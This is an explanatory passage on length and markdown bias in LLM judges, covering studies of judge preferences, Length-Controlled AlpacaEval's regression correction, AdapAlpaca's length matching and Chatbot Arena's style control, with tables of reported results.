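The experiments of 2024 used judges that have since been replaced. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested five somewhat newer ones, all released in 2024 or 2025. For the length test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add no new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs on which it prefers the longer answer minus the share on which it prefers the shorter one, so zero means no preference. In 16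 of the pairs, the expanded version came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original.

Two months later, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, published results for 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's and models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did not alter the answers. Using 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had already judged, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge.

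| Judge | Preference for longer answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

With 50 pairs, Llama's +0.44 means 22 more verdicts for the longer answer than for the shorter one. Claude's −0.12 means only six more for the shorter answer, which could be chance. All five judges could recognize a complete answer when the longer answer was also the better one. When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time.

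The preference for markdown was larger for every judge except Llama. Soumik compared text in markdown, a simple way of marking headings, bullet points and bold type, with plain prose that had the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge but GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This comparison is rough, because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on barely more than half the pairs. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so part of it may reflect a real gain in readability.

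Judges may also favor a style because it resembles their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This is relevant to the Tülu study because GPT-4 judged models trained on GPT-4's answers. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long medical answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. If that result is correct, some judges reward the kind of irrelevant text that GPT-4 rejected in 2024.

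The two length columns in the table measure different things. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, so even a weak length preference can decide the verdict. The MT-Bench answers also differ in correctness and relevance, which may outweigh length. A judge that used length only to break ties could have a high score on Soumik's test and a low correlation on MT-Bench. A judge that preferred somewhat longer answers but rejected very long ones could get the same results, because a correlation measures only a straight-line trend.

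But if better answers tend to be longer, an unbiased judge's preferences would probably correlate positively with length, rather than show a correlation near zero. Measuring the bias therefore requires human verdicts on the same pairs, and Norman and colleagues give no figure for how strongly those verdicts were related to length.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer answers more than people did. For overall quality, the judges favored the longer answer about as much as people did when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but by 9.1 percentage points more when one was at least twice as long as the other. The gap between judges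 and people was wider for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4 points).

Mikhailov and colleagues point out that these figures don't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers also had different content. Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't known how much people would have disagreed with each other.

Soumik's results are compatible with both of the other studies, but those two are harder to reconcile with each other. If a judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time and never calls a tie, the correlation between being longer and winning is about 0.3. Using the exact difference in length would change this figure somewhat, but probably wouldn't bring it below 0.011. Four judges appear in both studies, so the choice of judges doesn't explain the gap. The studies used different answers and gave the judges different instructions, and either difference might contribute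 to the gap.

Norman and colleagues warn that they used a single set of instructions and that their result doesn't mean the bias has gone. Soumik found that instructions can change a judge's preference for length. When the judges were asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and judged each pair in both orders, GPT-4o's length preference moved from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14. The same change raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%.

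## Correcting win rates for answer length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and then removes the part that depends on length. For most of the models tested, the corrected win rate changed less when the prompt asked for longer or shorter answers. The corrected rankings were also closer to those of Chatbot Arena's users. But the correction can remove credit for useful detail, and it doesn't adjust for factual errors or formatting.

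### How the correction works

The newer AlpacaEval uses the same 805 prompts as the one in the Tülu study, but GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, instead of just choosing an answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average about 2,000 characters, which is more than most tested models' answers do.

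Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's probability for each prompt with a logistic regression. Because the baseline never changes, its terms can merge with the tested model's, which leaves

q = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become more than 50%. The three terms inside the brackets are:

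- The model term, θ, which stands for how good the model's answers are compared with the baseline's, apart from length.
- The length term, φ · tanh(d / s). Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so each further addition of text counts for less. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters.
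- The instruction term, ψ · γ, in which γ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline and ψ how much this affects the tested model's chances. If GPT-4 Turbo is much better at coding than at other tasks, for example, its opponents will do worse on coding prompts. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The fitting has two steps. The researchers first estimate γ for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψ fixed at one. They then keep these values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. The best values are those that minimize the cross-entropy between the prediction q and the judge's probability y, averaged over the prompts:

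−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

Finally, they set the length term to zero on every prompt, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predictions again:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · γ)

In an invented example, a prompt has an instruction term of zero, a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted preference for the model is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. An answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's would raise the prediction only to 59%. Without the length term, the prediction is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, which favors the baseline.

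The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 40% against another, the second scores 60% against the first.

Each model has its own length coefficient, estimated by comparing that model's results on different prompts. If a model wins more often on prompts where it writes much more than the baseline, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The Tülu study's correlation, by contrast, compared the averages of different models. The difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's must vary from prompt to prompt, because otherwise the regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

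### Tests of the corrected win rate

Dubois and colleagues tested six models with their standard prompts, with an instruction to answer in as much detail as possible, and with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table compares results under the two instructions.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
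|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The normalized standard deviation across the three kinds of prompt fell from about 25% to 10%. However, the correction worked much better for some models than for others. It almost eliminated the gap between Mixtral's detailed and concise answers, but Claude 2.1's gap shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. Claude 2.1's improvement was larger in relative terms. Its detailed answers won 2.7 times as often as its concise ones before the correction and 1.7 times as often after it. Some gap may be justified, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

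The second test measured how closely the ranking of 38 models matched their ranking by users on Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual 5% standard. Chatbot Arena's scores were not corrected for length at the time, so a real improvement would suggest that the judge had favored length more than users did, but not that users were indifferent to it.

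The correction changed some models' rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, lost eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Before the correction, its win rate was higher than that of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. The largest losses were among open models trained on human or model preferences, which would make sense if their developers had exploited the judge's length bias.

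The researchers also replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large, and the order of the five models they compared stayed the same. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, but it also gave the other weaker models higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did.

### Cheating and two simpler corrections

Developers can exploit a correction for length by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and keeping only the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and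 barely affected models whose answers had not been manipulated. Other researchers later showed that a fixed, uninformative answer could score highly even on the corrected measure.

Users of AlpacaEval had already proposed two simpler corrections. One, the length-balanced win rate, is the average of a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 prompts and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter answer on 105 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%. The result is less stable because the 105 prompts count as much as the other 700.

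Dubois and colleagues calculated the length-normalized win rate by dividing the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. They tried several such functions and kept the one that performed best.

| Measure | Points gained by cutting bad answers | Sensitivity to prompts for length | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
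| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a few good answers left at full length can make up a whole group and count for half the score. The normalized rate does surprisingly well and resists this trick better than the regression. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression, partly because dividing by a function of length produces a number that no longer has the properties of a win rate.

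### When longer answers deserve to win

The regression doesn't account for what the extra text contains. In the worked example, the drop from 55% to 40% would be the same whether the longer answer was padded or included a warning that the user needed. If a model tends to write more when it has more to say, the correction removes some of the win rate it earned with useful content.

Hu and colleagues compared the corrected win rate with people's votes. Both measured how GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three different instructions fared against its ordinary answers.

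| Instruction | People's votes | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate was within about five points of the human result each time, while the corrected rate was off by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the judge has voted is unreliable, because length also affects what people prefer.

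Whether these figures count against the correction depends on what the win rate is supposed to measure. The same model wrote all the answers, so a measure of the model's ability should stay near 50% whatever the instructions, and the corrected rate comes closer to that than the raw one. But the raw rate is more useful here for someone who wants to know which answers people would rather receive. Dubois and colleagues wanted to measure the model's ability, and they argue that users usually think of an evaluation as being about a model, not a model together with its prompt. They also acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

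### Matching the lengths instead

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, corrects for length without a regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the one in the same length range. On the three sets of answers in the table above, the judge's win rates under AdapAlpaca were within about one point of human judges' win rates.

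They used it to study Tülu 2, the successor to the Tülu models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO had made the answers 39% to 45% longer, so length alone might have explained the higher win rates.

| Model | Average words | AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 204 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| with DPO | 283 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 193 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
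| with DPO | 277 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 184 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| with DPO | 267 | 15.7 | 17.9 |

The gains from DPO were smaller with matched lengths, but most of each gain remained. The 7B model gained 3.2 points instead of 4.7, and the 70B model gained 7.0 instead of 8.3. Length therefore seems to account for perhaps a third of the smallest model's gain and a sixth of the largest model's. All six models also did better under AdapAlpaca, probably because GPT-4 Turbo had benefited from the length of its usual answers, which averaged 363 words.

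The matching is fairly rough, since an answer of 210 words could be compared with one of 390. Hu and colleagues also point out that stretching or shortening an answer to fit a range may harm it. If the tested model writes 900 words on a question that needs one sentence, it is compared with another 900-word answer, so the needless length lowers its win rate little or not at all.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

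Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects only for length, though Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, such as lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organizers of Chatbot Arena applied a similar method to their users' votes. Their ranking already used a Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength β and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for four features of the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

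P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each z is a normalized version of (a − b) / (a + b), where a and b are the two answers' values for that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined value, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 before normalization for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. This regression uses the same length coefficient for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's.

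Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

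The changes in rank give a less simple picture.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up only two. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, especially when many models are nearly tied. Still, correcting only for length could miss much of the effect of style on individual models.

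Style control has the same basic weakness as AlpacaEval's correction. Answers that work through a mathematics problem step by step may be both longer and more often right, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and correctness on the vote. LMSYS called its analysis observational for this reason and said it wanted to run randomized trials.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, still uses style control. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. The importance of style seems to have changed little during 2025, as LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable coefficients in votes from April to July. In April 2025, Arena tried adding the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answers to its style controls. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena added terms for two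 biases it had found in a new source of votes: users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company.

### What agreement with users leaves out

Dubois and colleagues checked their corrected win rates against users' votes on Chatbot Arena, not against tests with known answers. They call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy. With a correlation of 0.98, the corrected AlpacaEval is a good and much cheaper substitute for those votes, but this doesn't show that its win rates reflect knowledge or mathematical ability. Among the strong models that Feuer and colleagues compared, rankings based on the votes agreed only moderately with benchmark rankings.

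Arena has since measured factual accuracy directly. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that bases 75% of a model's score on users' votes and 25% on automated fact-checking (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). Arena checked more than two million claims from real conversations and found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and accuracy scores. Most of the models that users liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased.

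Accuracy in this sense also differs from benchmark ability. It depends on the share of a model's claims that are true, so a model can do well by making few claims. But the finding confirms that a measure can match users' preferences closely and still be a poor guide to whether the answers are correct. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind AlpacaEval, similarly warns in the software's documentation that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy and that the prompts may not represent advanced uses.

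AlpacaEval's public leaderboard appears to be out of date. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, dates the last official update to December 27, 2024, so the leaderboard has no scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Developers can still run the published code on newer models.
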